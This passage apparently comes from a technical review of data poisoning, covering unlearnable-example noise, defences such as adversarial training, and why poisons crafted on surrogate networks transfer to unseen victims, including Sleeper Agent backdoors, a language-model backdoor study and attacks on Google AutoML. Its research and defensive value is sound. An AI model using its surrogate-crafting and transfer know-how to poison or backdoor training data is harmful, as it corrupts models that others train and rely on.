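Feng and colleagues found a clue to why this works when they gave their trained victims the noise without the test images. The victims still predicted the correct label of the underlying image 95.15% of the time on MNIST, 93.00% on ImageNet and 72.98% on CIFAR-10. They had learned to classify by the noise, which was of little use on clean test images because those have none.

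The generator had never trained on these test images either, so it must have classified them well enough to add noise that, in effect, encodes each image's label.

Such faint noise can dominate training because its effect adds up over many pixels. Suppose the noise changes each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8/255, up or down in a pattern specific to the class. A unit whose weights are +1 and −1 in the same pattern adds these changes up to about 96 times the full range of a single value. For another class, whose pattern is unrelated, the changes mostly cancel out.

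Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, showed that the noise from all four attacks is this simple. They trained a linear classifier to predict each image's label from its noise alone. It reached 100% training accuracy on DeepConfuse, error-minimising noise, neural tangent noise and class-targeted adversarial examples, and 91.5% on the basic adversarial examples. A linear classifier reached only 49.9% on the clean images.

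Yu and colleagues tested whether this property is enough to cause the damage by making noise without a surrogate or optimisation. They scattered random points around the corners of a many-dimensional cube, one corner per class, and turned the points into faint image patterns. This noise was about as harmful as the crafted kind and took seconds to make for ImageNet, where earlier attacks needed dozens of hours. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar effect with a single random pattern per class, although a victim could avoid most of that damage by stopping training at about the 15th epoch.

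The shortcut account explains why the poisons transfer well, since almost any classifier can learn a pattern that a linear one can. It may also explain why Yuan and Wu's attack needs large blocks, because noise computed separately for each image need not be consistent within a class.

Reliance on arbitrary patterns doesn't fully explain accuracies below 10%, because a victim that relied on them should still score about 10% by chance when they were missing. Fowl and colleagues offer an explanation for poisons that are adversarial examples. If the attacker pushes dog images towards "cat", the added noise contains features that real cats have, and the victim learns to associate them with the label "dog". It then classifies clean cats as dogs. In their experiments, victims confused the pairs of classes that the attacker had chosen. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled each poison with the class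 that the attacker's network assigned to it, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisons scored 75.69% instead of 6.25%. A victim couldn't use this relabelling as a defence, because computing the labels requires the attacker's network or clean data to train a similar one.

Linear separability isn't necessary either. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, point to autoregressive noise, in which each value depends on its neighbours, as a counterexample. They fitted logistic regression to whole noisy images, since a victim never has the noise separately. Its accuracy was 48.04% on clean images, 48.75% with autoregressive noise and 99.79% with neural tangent noise. A victim could therefore detect neural tangent noise with a quick linear fit before training a network.

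### Clean data and countermeasures

The owner cannot change the noise after releasing the data, but whoever trains on it can try any number of countermeasures, the easiest of which is to find some clean data.

When 80% of CIFAR-10 carried error-minimising noise, ResNet-18 still reached 86.85% accuracy. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 84.30%, so the noisy images helped a little. Fowl and colleagues used adversarial examples as poisons and, also with 20% of the images clean, measured 88.23% with the poisons and 87.90% without them. With half the images clean, the poisons lowered accuracy from 92.48% to 92.20%. Yuan and Wu found the same pattern for DeepConfuse and their own attack. This kind of noise therefore does very little damage to a model unless it covers nearly all the data, but it still removes most of the images' training value, which may be all their owner wants.

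How much augmentation helps the victim model depends on the augmentation and the poison. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, raised ResNet-18's accuracy on error-minimising noise from 19.93% to 58.51%. On class-targeted adversarial examples, it raised accuracy to only 15.86%. Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, barely changed accuracy on either poison.

Transformations that target the noise work better. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe earlier studies in which converting images to greyscale or compressing them as JPEGs weakened many of these attacks, including the neural tangent one. Another method adds random noise to the images and then removes it with a diffusion model, which also removes much of the attacker's noise. Defenders can also remove the shortcut itself. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed the linearly separable patterns from data with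 neural tangent noise, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 40.78% to 82.21%.

#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most reliable defence against the original four attacks. At each step, the victim finds the perturbation within a chosen radius that most increases the loss, and trains on the image with that perturbation added. The network learns to give the same answer for every image within the radius. Since the clean original lies within ε of each noisy image, the network is likely to classify the original correctly too. With this defence, ResNet-18 recovered to 83.01% accuracy when the poisons were adversarial examples and about 85% when they were error-minimising noise.

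This takes the victim more computing time and lowers accuracy. Both accuracy figures are about 10 points below ordinary training on clean data, and the loss can be much larger on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 trained on clean images.

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adapts error-minimising noise to this defence. The attacker chooses noise that keeps the loss low even after the victim has added the worst perturbation within its radius:

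min over θ and δ of the average of max over ρ of ℓ(x + δ + ρ, y; θ),

where ρ is the victim's perturbation.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong tested this attack and seven others on CIFAR-10. The victim models were a ResNet-50 initialized with pretrained weights and a VGG19 trained adversarially with a radius of 4/255. Adversarial training on clean data typically gives about 85% accuracy.

| Noise | Pretrained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained VGG19 |
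|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent | 55.32% | 83.41% |
| DeepConfuse | 40.21% | 84.91% |
| Error-minimising | 30.76% | 72.41% |
| Adversarial examples | 76.56% | 85.11% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 47.30% | 85.84% |
| Robust error-minimising | 52.88% | 51.09% |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 32.21% | 12.20% |
| Autoregressive | 57.95% | 79.94% |

Adversarial training almost completely undid most of the attacks. The clear exception was One-Pixel Shortcut, which changes a single pixel in the images of each class. It can change that pixel by far more than 4/255, which probably puts the clean image outside the region where adversarial training keeps the network's output the same. The attack therefore falls outside the usual perturbation bound, although one odd pixel may be no easier for a person to notice than faint noise across the whole image.

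Adversarial examples did the least damage to the pretrained victim but the most in Fowl and colleagues' tests on victims trained from scratch, so the ranking depends on the experiment. Part of the change may be because a pretrained network has useful features before it trains on any noise, but differences in how the two teams crafted the noise could also contribute. Hapuarachchi and Xiong also cite studies in which neural tangent noise, error-minimising noise and adversarial examples failed to protect data from contrastive learning, which learns features without using labels.

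## Why a poison made on one model can work on another

Noise added to every training image transfers well because it gives almost any classifier an easy pattern to learn. That doesn't explain why a small set of poisons transfers, because the victim then trains mostly on clean images. Poisons whose features surround the target's work on any linear last layer, but only if the victim's features resemble the surrogate's. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived a more general explanation by comparing the gradients of the surrogate and the victim.

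### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Let g be the gradient of the victim's validation loss with respect to one poison's pixels. This is the derivative from the bilevel problem, so it includes the poison's effect on the trained weights. If the attacker changes the poison by a small δ, the victim's validation loss rises by about g · δ.

An attacker who knows the victim and can move the poison a distance ε should move it along g, which raises the loss by ε‖g‖. An attacker who has only a surrogate moves the poison along the surrogate's gradient, ĝ. The victim's loss then rises by about

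ε · ‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g).

If a step has length 0.5 and the victim's gradient has length 4, a white-box step gains 2. The surrogate's step gains 0.6 if the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.3. At a cosine of zero the surrogate's step gains nothing, and at a negative cosine it makes the victim slightly better. A cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, since two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images usually have a cosine within 0.04 of zero.

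The formula contains two of the three quantities that Demontis and colleagues define:

- **Gradient size** is ‖g‖, the length of the victim's gradient. It limits how much any small change to the poison can achieve, whichever surrogate the attacker uses.
- **Gradient alignment** is the cosine, the share of the white-box gain that the surrogate's step keeps.

The formula applies when ε limits the straight-line distance. Under the usual bound on each pixel, the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of ĝ, so alignment depends on how often the signs of ĝ and g agree. If all pixels matter equally and the signs agree on 60% of them, the step keeps 20% of the white-box gain.

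Gradient matching also uses a cosine, but it compares gradients with respect to the weights of a single network. That comparison doesn't work between two architectures because their weights are different. Their gradients with respect to the input can still be compared if both take the same pixels.

The third quantity, **loss variability**, is the variance of the surrogate's loss when the attacker trains it on different samples of the same kind of data. Suppose three surrogates trained with the same poison have validation losses of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The variance is about 0.007, so the victim will probably have a similar loss. If the losses are 0.2, 2.0 and 3.8, the average is the same but the variance is 2.16, and the poison's effect may depend on peculiarities of one training sample.

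Gradient size and variability are comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm, so a linear classifier with a larger gradient than a neural network isn't necessarily more vulnerable. Gradient alignment, however, can be compared across different kinds of surrogate.

### Tests on digits and faces

Demontis and colleagues crafted poisons that lower accuracy, using linear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (another linear model) and support vector machines with curved boundaries. They trained a simpler version of each with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its data, and a more complex version with weak regularisation. They tested the poisons on these eight models and on random forests, small fully connected networks and a convolutional network.

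In one task, the victim models distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s after training on 500 digits, with poisons making up as much as 20% of the training set. In the other, they distinguished photographs of one well-known person from those of five others, using 300 training images. The researchers repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data.

When the attacker knew the victim model, the more complex version of a model was generally easier to poison than the simpler one and had larger gradients. Surrogates that were better aligned with the victim tended to produce poisons that looked more like those made on the victim itself and came closer to doing as much damage as a white-box attack.

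Demontis and colleagues found that a smooth, stable surrogate mattered less for poisoning than for evasion attacks, where strongly regularised surrogates worked best. For poisoning, the best surrogate usually matched the victim's complexity, and among support vector machines the more variable surrogates even transferred better. Their explanation is that the poisoning objective was already fairly stable for most of these classifiers, so alignment mattered more.

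Matching complexity is only a rough rule. Poisons made on simple logistic and ridge surrogates transferred better to linear victims in general, and on the faces, simple and complex surrogates did not differ significantly in average success. Demontis and colleagues suspect the small training sets were responsible. The rule is useful mainly because an attacker can't measure alignment without access to the victim, but may be able to estimate how strongly the victim was regularised.

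### Evidence from deep networks

Demontis and colleagues crafted none of their poisons on neural-network surrogates, because they considered efficient accuracy-degrading poisoning attacks on neural networks an open problem. They tested networks only as victims of poisons made on simpler models, so extending the findings to poisons crafted on deep networks is an inference.

Later results on neural networks fit the theory only partly. The cosine between two models' gradients is the same whichever one is the surrogate. Dividing the damage from transferred poisons by the damage from poisons made on the victim itself cancels out gradient size, so under the theory the ratio should be similar in both directions and never exceed 1. In the MNIST experiments by Lu and colleagues, the ratio was 1.15 when poisons made on a convolutional network attacked logistic regression, but 0.24 in the other direction.

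The two ratios are far apart, although the changes in accuracy are small and the theory concerns loss. Demontis and colleagues also saw ratios above 1. They suggested that a large-capacity network can fit odd-looking points without changing how it classifies the rest. This is consistent with the results here, where the logistic poisons were visibly altered and those made on the convolutional network were not. They also suggested that a smoother surrogate can lead the attacker to better poisons, but that doesn't fit here because logistic regression is the simpler model. Huang and colleagues also found that MetaPoison's poisons transferred better in one direction than the other between some architectures.

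Experiments have given less support to the advice to match the surrogate's complexity to the victim's. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) tested an attack that perturbs only part of the training set, using VGG16, ResNet-18 and a three-layer convolutional network as surrogates. Poisons made on the three-layer network did the most damage, and their advantage was clearest against DenseNet-121, a far deeper victim. The proposed reason is that this attack has to bring two models' weights closer together, which is easier when there are fewer weights, so the result may be specific to the attack. But *Trainwreck* (2023) also reports that a surrogate with an architecture similar to the victim's had no noticeable advantage.

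How well adversarial examples fool other networks doesn't reliably predict how well they poison them either. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022), CIFAR-10 examples crafted with 250 gradient steps fooled other trained networks more often than those crafted with 100. Yet they were weaker poisons, because victims trained on them reached a peak accuracy of 57.30%, compared with 45.02% for the 100-step examples. The paper instead attributes a poison's strength to how quickly it is learned, which is close to the shortcut account. These results don't directly contradict Demontis and colleagues, because fooling a trained network depends on a different gradient from the one that passes through training.

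#### Do different networks respond to data in the same way?

The closest recent measurement of alignment on deep networks comes from research on choosing training data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) used ResNets of very different widths to estimate how much each training image helps or harms each test prediction. The paper then tested how well these estimates predicted the largest network's losses after it trained on random subsets of the data.

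On ImageNet, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses peaked at about 0.21. It fell only to 0.19 when the estimates came from networks 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the estimates became much worse only when the network used to make them was more than 1,000 times smaller. Training images that help or harm a narrow ResNet therefore tend to do the same to a wide one.

Khaddaj and colleagues also trained language models on ten different collections of text. Across these collections, the losses of models with 57 million weights correlated closely with those of models with 760 million. Models with 40 million weights were less reliable, with weak correlations on two of six test sets.

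This indirectly supports the idea that models can share useful gradients. A correlation of 0.21 leaves most of the variation unexplained, partly because training is random and the estimates are imperfect. The ResNets also differed only in width, and nobody had optimised the images to do harm. An attacker looks for unusual images with an extreme effect on the surrogate, and agreement between networks could be lower for such images.

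*Pick Your Poison* (2026) tests whether selected poisons transfer by choosing sets of backdoor examples on one language model and using them on nine others. Many of the sets did better than random ones for backdoors involving refusal or compliance, but results were more mixed for a third kind of backdoor.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) provides some new evidence on gradient size from 110-layer networks trained with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image. Stronger penalties made a backdoor less successful on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but always reduced test accuracy. The penalised gradient describes sensitivity to the image being classified, whereas gradient size in a poisoning attack describes sensitivity to a training image. The attack also used wrong labels, and it had no surrogate, so the experiment doesn't test transfer.

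### What the usual remedies do

Crafting poisons on several surrogates can improve alignment by averaging their gradients. The parts that the surrogates share add up, while the parts peculiar to each one tend to cancel. Suppose m surrogates have gradients of equal length, each with a cosine of c with the victim's gradient and p with one another's. The average gradient then has a cosine with the victim's of

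c / √((1 + (m − 1)p) / m).

With c = 0.3 and eight surrogates that have nothing in common except what they share with the victim (p = 0.09), the cosine rises to 0.66, and the step in the earlier example would gain 1.3 instead of 0.6. If the surrogates are more alike (p = 0.5), eight of them raise the cosine only to 0.40, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.42. An attacker benefits more from varied surrogates than from many similar ones. Averaging can also weaken the attack on a network that was already among the surrogates, because its gradient is now only part of the average.

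Dropout during crafting averages out effects that depend on particular units, but the versions of the surrogate it produces share most of their weights, so their gradients are probably similar.

Demontis and colleagues poisoned models whose training problems are convex. Such a model reaches essentially the same solution from any starting point, so restarting the surrogate from new random weights would change little. A deep network's solution does depend on its starting weights, and restarts favour poisons that work across many training runs. This may explain why restarts helped MetaPoison, but they don't make the surrogate more like a different architecture.

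Augmentation during crafting averages the gradient over shifted and flipped copies of each poison. Effects that depend on exact pixel positions largely cancel, leaving those more likely to survive the victim's own augmentation. Chen and colleagues found that when the attacker didn't know the victim's settings, crafting without augmentation worked reasonably well in every case. But Geiping and colleagues found that poisons crafted without augmentation did badly against victims that used it, so the best choice may depend on the attack.

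Another approach replaces the average with a worst case. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shifts the surrogate's weights a fixed distance in the direction that most weakens the attack, then crafts the poisons against the shifted model. Suppose one set of poisons gives the attacker a loss of 0.1 at the surrogate's own weights but 3 nearby, and another gives 0.4 and 0.8. This method would choose the second set, whereas ordinary crafting would choose the first. It needs only one surrogate, but the shifted models all have that surrogate's architecture. He and colleagues acknowledge this, though they report better transfer to other architectures too. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) applies the same idea to recommender systems.

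### Where the first-order account breaks

The formula treats the victim's loss as a straight line. Engstrom and colleagues use a standard measure of how far that is from the truth: a number β that limits how much the gradient can change per unit of distance. The actual gain from a step is then at least

ε · ‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g) − ½βε².

If β is 8 in the earlier example, the white-box step is certain to gain at least 1. The surrogate's step has a forecast gain of 0.6, but curvature could turn that into a loss of as much as 0.4. The attacker would have to shorten the step to less than 0.3 to be sure of any gain. Poor alignment therefore makes an attack less effective and more sensitive to curvature. In ordinary deep training, where Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite metagradients, β may be too large to guarantee a gain from any useful step.

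Small differences can also compound during training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network for a while, copied it, changed the copy's weights slightly and trained both on identical batches. Changing a single weight early in training led to two different solutions, with higher loss on the straight line between them. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Wider networks and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start made training more stable but didn't remove the early sensitivity.

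A poison in an early batch also changes the weights slightly, so it could lead the victim to a solution that a derivative computed on the surrogate doesn't describe. The attack can still work, because two networks with different weights can make the same mistake on a target. Kwok and colleagues also found that the distance between the networks didn't grow exponentially, the way it would in a simple chaotic system.

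Pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialised ones. First-order forecasts should therefore be more reliable for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, especially when the surrogate and victim start from the same weights, as language models often do. But stability varied considerably between tasks, and in some cases more pretraining made language models less stable.

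## Reported success on architectures the attacker did not use

Pretrained networks train more stably than randomly initialised ones, so poisons should transfer to an unfamiliar network more easily when the victim fine-tunes than when it trains from scratch. The papers that introduced the main small-budget attacks on images report tests of both cases. In these tests, the attacker did not know the victim's weights, and often did not know its architecture, but knew nearly everything else. The attacker had the exact target image, chose which images to poison, and usually trained surrogates on the same data as the victim.

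Some victims in these tests share an architecture with one of the surrogates and differ only in their weights, while held-out victims have an architecture that none of the surrogates uses. Published averages often combine results for both, which makes transfer between architectures look better or worse than it was.

### Victims that fine-tune a pretrained network

Zhu and colleagues designed the test that later work on Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope reused. They pretrained surrogate and victim models on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned the victims on 500 others. They poisoned five of the 500 (1%), all ships, so that the victims would classify one particular frog as a ship, and repeated the attack for 50 different frogs. The perturbation bound was 25.5/255, about three times the 8/255 that later became common.

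The attacker crafted the poisons on 18 surrogate networks from six architectures: SENet18, ResNet-50, ResNeXt29, DPN92, MobileNet-V2 and GoogLeNet. The eight victims were one new network of each of these architectures, plus a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121, which the attacker had not used. When only the victims' last layer was fine-tuned, using the Adam optimiser, feature collision succeeded at most half the time on every victim. Convex Polytope's success rate was near or above 50% on most of them.

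Aghakhani and colleagues repeated this with Bullseye Polytope, limiting each attack to 800 crafting steps. With five poisons, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 42.5% of the time on average across the eight victims, and Convex Polytope 37.25%. With ten poisons, the rates were 57.75% and 51.25%. The attacker had used the architectures of six of the eight victims, so these averages mostly measure transfer to new weights.

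Aghakhani and colleagues tested all 90 pairs of classes with five targets each. A version of Bullseye Polytope that averages several dropout draws succeeded 40.83% of the time, compared with 47.25% for frogs and ships, so that pair was slightly easier to attack than average. The attack did much worse when the attacker wanted the target classified as an aeroplane or a deer.

#### Why the attack fails on some targets

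The proof behind both attacks assumes that the victim learns the label of every poison, but the victims in this test often didn't. With five poisons, they classified about 84% of the poisons as ships. Aghakhani and colleagues traced most failed attacks to targets that had clean frogs near them in the victim's feature space. Those frogs kept the target classified correctly, and in most cases they also caused the victim to classify a few of the poisons as frogs.

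The attack's success rate rose from 28% with three poisons to 57.75% with ten. The extra poisons helped because they outnumbered the clean frogs near the target. The crafting loss hardly changed, so they did not surround the target any better.

Loosening the perturbation bound made much less difference. Success was 4.5% at a bound of about 3/255, 33% at about 8/255 and 40% at about 13/255, and it stayed near 40% up to 77/255. The generous bound in the original test therefore explains only a small part of its success, since the attack kept more than three quarters of its effect at 8/255.

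#### Dropout

To show that leaving dropout on during crafting helps, Zhu and colleagues present loss curves for a single target. Dropout lowered the victims' loss for feature collision and lowered it considerably more for Convex Polytope, but loss curves for one target are weak evidence for a general claim about success rates.

Aghakhani and colleagues reported that averaging three dropout draws per step raised Bullseye Polytope's success by 8.5 percentage points when victims fine-tuned every layer. The same averaging did not help Convex Polytope.

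#### Surrogates trained on other images

Both teams also tested an attacker who knew less, by splitting the data so that the surrogate and victim models shared either half of their pretraining images or none.

Aghakhani and colleagues found that the attacks did much worse when the attacker's and victim's networks shared no training images. Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope both succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time, with hardly any difference between them. When half of the images overlapped, Bullseye Polytope kept an advantage of 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the number of dropout draws. Overlap in the data therefore mattered more than the choice of attack. The victims in these runs also had half as many pretraining images as before, which may account for some of the decline.

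Zhu and colleagues tested poisons crafted with 12 surrogates from four architectures. When the surrogates and victims had no training images in common, the poisons worked better on large networks, such as DPN92 and the held-out DenseNet-121, than on small ones, such as SENet18 and the held-out MobileNet-V2. They suggest this is because large networks overfit more to their training set. If so, a victim's size can matter as much as whether the attacker has used its architecture.

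#### A single surrogate

Bullseye poisons crafted on only one surrogate network barely transfer, even to another network with the same architecture. The benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues includes Bullseye poisons crafted on one ResNet-18, with 25 poisons among 2,500 fine-tuning images and a perturbation bound of 8/255. On that same network, they succeeded in 85% of 100 trials. Aghakhani and colleagues tested these published poisons on more victim networks in which only the last layer was fine-tuned. Success fell to 10% on a ResNet-18 with different weights, 8% on ResNet-34 and 6% on ResNet-50.

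Nearly all of the drop therefore came from changing the weights. Changing the architecture as well lowered success by only a few more points, although success was already too low to fall much further. An attacker who targets a frozen feature extractor needs either that exact network or a varied set of surrogates, and knowing only the architecture helps very little.

#### When the victim fine-tunes every layer

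Zhu and colleagues found that when victims fine-tuned every layer, poisons built only from the last layer's features never succeeded on ResNet-50, which was one of the surrogates, and succeeded most often on ResNet-18, which was not. They attribute this to how well each victim generalises, since a network that reliably recognises frogs can learn to label the poisons as frogs without misclassifying the target.

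Poisons built from several layers worked much better. Using 12 surrogate networks from SENet18, ResNet-50, ResNeXt29 and DPN92, Zhu and colleagues reported more than 60% success on new networks of each architecture. But the attack rarely worked on GoogLeNet, which was now left out of the surrogates.

Aghakhani and colleagues state that Bullseye Polytope improves on Convex Polytope by 26.75% in this setting, meaning percentage points. Each average covers 50 targets and eight victims, or 400 trials, so the gain is exactly 107 more successes. The version without repeated dropout draws gained 18.25 points, or 73 successes. The difference between the two gains is the 8.5 that they report separately for the repeated draws, and relative improvements would not subtract in this way.

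The gain also varied widely between victims. Four had architectures familiar to the attacker, and four were held out: MobileNet-V2, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. The gain was about 24 points on the first three held-out networks, but neither attack transferred to GoogLeNet. If GoogLeNet's gain is counted as zero, the average gain was about 18 points across the held-out victims and about 35 across the familiar ones. Aghakhani and colleagues describe the improvement as especially large on unfamiliar architectures, but by these averages it was larger on the familiar ones.

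The comparison may also favour Bullseye Polytope. Aghakhani and colleagues stopped both attacks after 1,500 steps to save time, but Zhu and colleagues had allowed Convex Polytope up to 4,000. An attacker with little computing time would still prefer Bullseye Polytope, but some of the 26.75-point gap may come from a difference in how quickly the attacks converge.

Both teams suggest that GoogLeNet resisted the poisons because its design differs more from the surrogates than those of the other victims. This is plausible, since GoogLeNet runs filters of several sizes side by side, while ResNet-18 is a shallower network from the same family as one of the surrogates. But GoogLeNet might also be hard to poison under full fine-tuning regardless of the surrogates used. Crafting poisons on GoogLeNet itself would distinguish between the two explanations.

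### Victims trained from scratch

MetaPoison and gradient matching were both tested on held-out architectures, using CIFAR-10 with at most 1% of the training images poisoned. The results look contradictory.

#### MetaPoison

Huang and colleagues crafted poisons on each of three architectures and trained victim networks with the other two. The architectures were ConvNetBN, a six-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation; VGG13, a plain 13-layer network; and ResNet20, whose skip connections carry signals past some of the layers. The poisons were again 500 dog images aimed at ten target birds, with the same bound and colour shift.

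Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two architectures, close to their 72% success rate on ResNet20 itself. Poisons made on VGG13 succeeded much less often on ResNet20 than ResNet20's poisons did on VGG13.

Huang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation, which VGG13 lacks, may act as a regulariser while the attacker crafts the poisons. They didn't isolate its effect, and VGG13 and ResNet20 also differ in depth and skip connections. They advise crafting poisons on the strongest architecture available, in this case ResNet20.

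Poisons made on ConvNetBN with one learning rate, one batch size and no regularisation still worked on ConvNetBN victims trained with other settings, though large changes to the learning rate or batch size weakened the attack somewhat. These tests used 30 victims for each of the ten birds, so the result is fairly precise for that one architecture.

Huang and colleagues tried every combination of classes, using a tenth of CIFAR-10 and a budget of 10%, and found that dogs and birds were about average in difficulty. But the victim models, which trained without augmentation, were probably easy to poison, and ResNet20 reached only about 80% accuracy on clean test images.

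#### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching under less favourable conditions, on 100 fixed scenarios from Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark. The budget was also 500 images, the bound was 8/255 with no colour shift, and the victims were more accurate. The table gives the share of the 100 attacks that succeeded on each victim.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
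|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two each of ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Poisons made on one ResNet-18 kept 80% of their success on MobileNet-V2 but only 18% on VGG11. With 100 trials, each success rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The drop on VGG11 is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but the drop on MobileNet-V2 is less certain.

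The 8% success rate on VGG11 shows a failure to transfer rather than a network that is simply hard to poison. Success rose to 35% when VGG11 was among the surrogates, and other gradient-matching experiments that used it as both surrogate and victim succeeded about three quarters of the time, though with a looser perturbation bound.

Geiping and colleagues attribute the difference to MobileNet-V2 being similar to ResNet-18. Both use skip connections, which VGG11 lacks. But the later experiments with guided diffusion don't fit this explanation well, because ordinary gradient matching from a ResNet-18 sometimes worked on ResNet-34 but never on MobileNet-V2. Those experiments used at most a fifth as many poisons as the earlier ones and only ten pairs of classes, so a few targets could have changed the result.

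MetaPoison's transfer from ResNet20 to VGG13 is even harder to reconcile with the result for VGG11. Several differences between the experiments could be responsible:

- MetaPoison uses 24 partly trained surrogates, while gradient matching uses one finished network.
- Its poisons also had a colour shift, which may survive a change of architecture better than fine pixel patterns do.
- Its victims trained without augmentation and were less accurate.

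No experiment varied these factors one at a time. Gradient matching did better in the direct comparison on ResNet-18, but that comparison involved no change of architecture. These results therefore don't show which method works better on architectures the attacker did not use.

#### ImageNet

Geiping and colleagues also made poisons on several common ImageNet networks and tested them on the others, with a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 16/255. Poisons made on one architecture could make another misclassify the target. Each combination had ten runs, so one more success raises its rate by ten percentage points, and small differences between architectures mean little.

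#### Backdoors

Transfer is harder for a backdoor because it has to work on many images. Souri and colleagues designed Sleeper Agent for an attacker who knows neither the victim's architecture nor its training procedure, and they report that it works under those conditions. The attack may be much weaker when there are few poisons. In their later paper on guided diffusion, which uses Sleeper Agent as a baseline, 50 of its poisons made on a ResNet-18 produced a backdoor that worked on only about a tenth of patched images when the victim was a VGG11 or a MobileNet-V2.

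Such rates are comparable to ordinary error rates. In the original Sleeper Agent experiments, clean VGG11 and MobileNet-V2 networks misclassified 9% and 11% of unpatched images from the attacked class. Those errors were spread over nine other classes, while the attack succeeds only when an image is assigned to the one class the attacker chose, so the backdoor probably still had some effect, though it would be of little practical use.

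### Google's AutoML service

Testing an attack on a commercial service avoids the problem of researchers choosing their own victim models. Google Cloud AutoML accepted a labelled dataset and returned a trained classifier without revealing its architecture or how it was trained, so the service may have fine-tuned a pretrained network instead of training one from scratch.

Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog images that they had poisoned using ResNet20. They trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. At a poison budget of 0.5%, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time and had little effect on overall accuracy. It succeeded 70% of the time on their own held-out victim models, but with twice the budget.

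Geiping and colleagues attacked the same service with ImageNet, using a ResNet-18 as the surrogate. They poisoned 0.1% of the images and raised the bound to 32/255, twice the bound in their other ImageNet transfer tests. They tried to get one photograph of an otter classified as a Labrador and trained the service's model five times. "Labrador" was the model's top label in one run and among its top five labels in all five.

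By the measure used elsewhere, this is one success in five for a single target. The ranking suggests that the poisons had some influence every time, but part of the effect may come from resemblance, since an otter looks more like a Labrador than like most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Rankings from clean AutoML models would show how much came from the poisons.

### Comparing the experiments

The table lists the main results with reported rates. These results differ too much in regime, budget, bound and number of trials to tell from the rates which attack transfers best. The first two rows are directly comparable, as are the two for gradient matching on CIFAR-10.

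| Attack | Surrogates | Victim | Regime | Poisons | ε (out of 255) | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex Polytope | 18 networks, six architectures | Average of eight, two held out | Last layer | 10 of 500 | 25.5 | 50 targets, 8 victims each | 51% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 18 networks, six architectures | Average of eight, two held out | Last layer | 10 of 500 | 25.5 | 50 targets, 8 victims each | 58% |
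| Bullseye Polytope | One ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Last layer | 25 of 2,500 | 8 | 100 | 6% |
| MetaPoison | 24 ResNet20s | ConvNetBN and VGG13 | From scratch | 500 of 50,000 | 8, plus colour shift | 10 targets | over 70% |
| MetaPoison | 24 ResNet20s | Google AutoML, CIFAR-10 | Undisclosed | 0.5% | 8, plus colour shift | 10 targets, 2 victims each | over 15% |
| Gradient matching | One ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | From scratch | 500 of 50,000 | 8 | 100 | 36% |
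| Gradient matching | One ResNet-18 | VGG11 | From scratch | 500 of 50,000 | 8 | 100 | 8% |
| Gradient matching | One ResNet-18 | Google AutoML, ImageNet | Undisclosed | 0.1% | 32 | 1 target, 5 victims | 1 in 5 |

#### What several surrogates add

Crafting poisons on several copies of one architecture helps mainly against victims with that architecture. Using four ResNet-18s instead of one helped gradient matching on ResNet-18 but made no difference on MobileNet-V2 or VGG11. Souri and colleagues likewise recommend several copies to make Sleeper Agent more reliable across random starting weights. This fits the gradient-alignment argument that averaging similar surrogates adds little.

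Adding other architectures helped much more in one case. Using six surrogate networks, two each of three architectures, raised gradient matching's success on VGG11 from 7% or 8% to 35%. Geiping and colleagues present this as a way to make the same poisons work across architectures. But VGG11 was one of the three, so the experiment shows that an attacker can prepare for several likely victims at once, not that variety helps against a network the attacker didn't anticipate. The same mixture helped much less with the backdoors made with guided diffusion.

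In the fine-tuning experiments, poisons crafted with varied surrogates often worked on held-out networks. Most of those victims were fairly close relatives of a surrogate, with the exception of GoogLeNet, the most distant one. MetaPoison, however, needed only copies of ResNet20 to attack two quite different networks. Varied surrogates are the safer choice for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture, but they are not always necessary and do not always suffice.

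#### Which surrogates produce poisons that transfer

Poisons crafted on residual networks such as ResNet20 gave the best results in MetaPoison, but in gradient matching, poisons crafted on a ResNet-18 gave poor results on VGG11. Crafting on the strongest architecture is therefore not reliable across attacks. These papers rarely vary the surrogate's size alone, so they don't establish whether a large or small surrogate is better.

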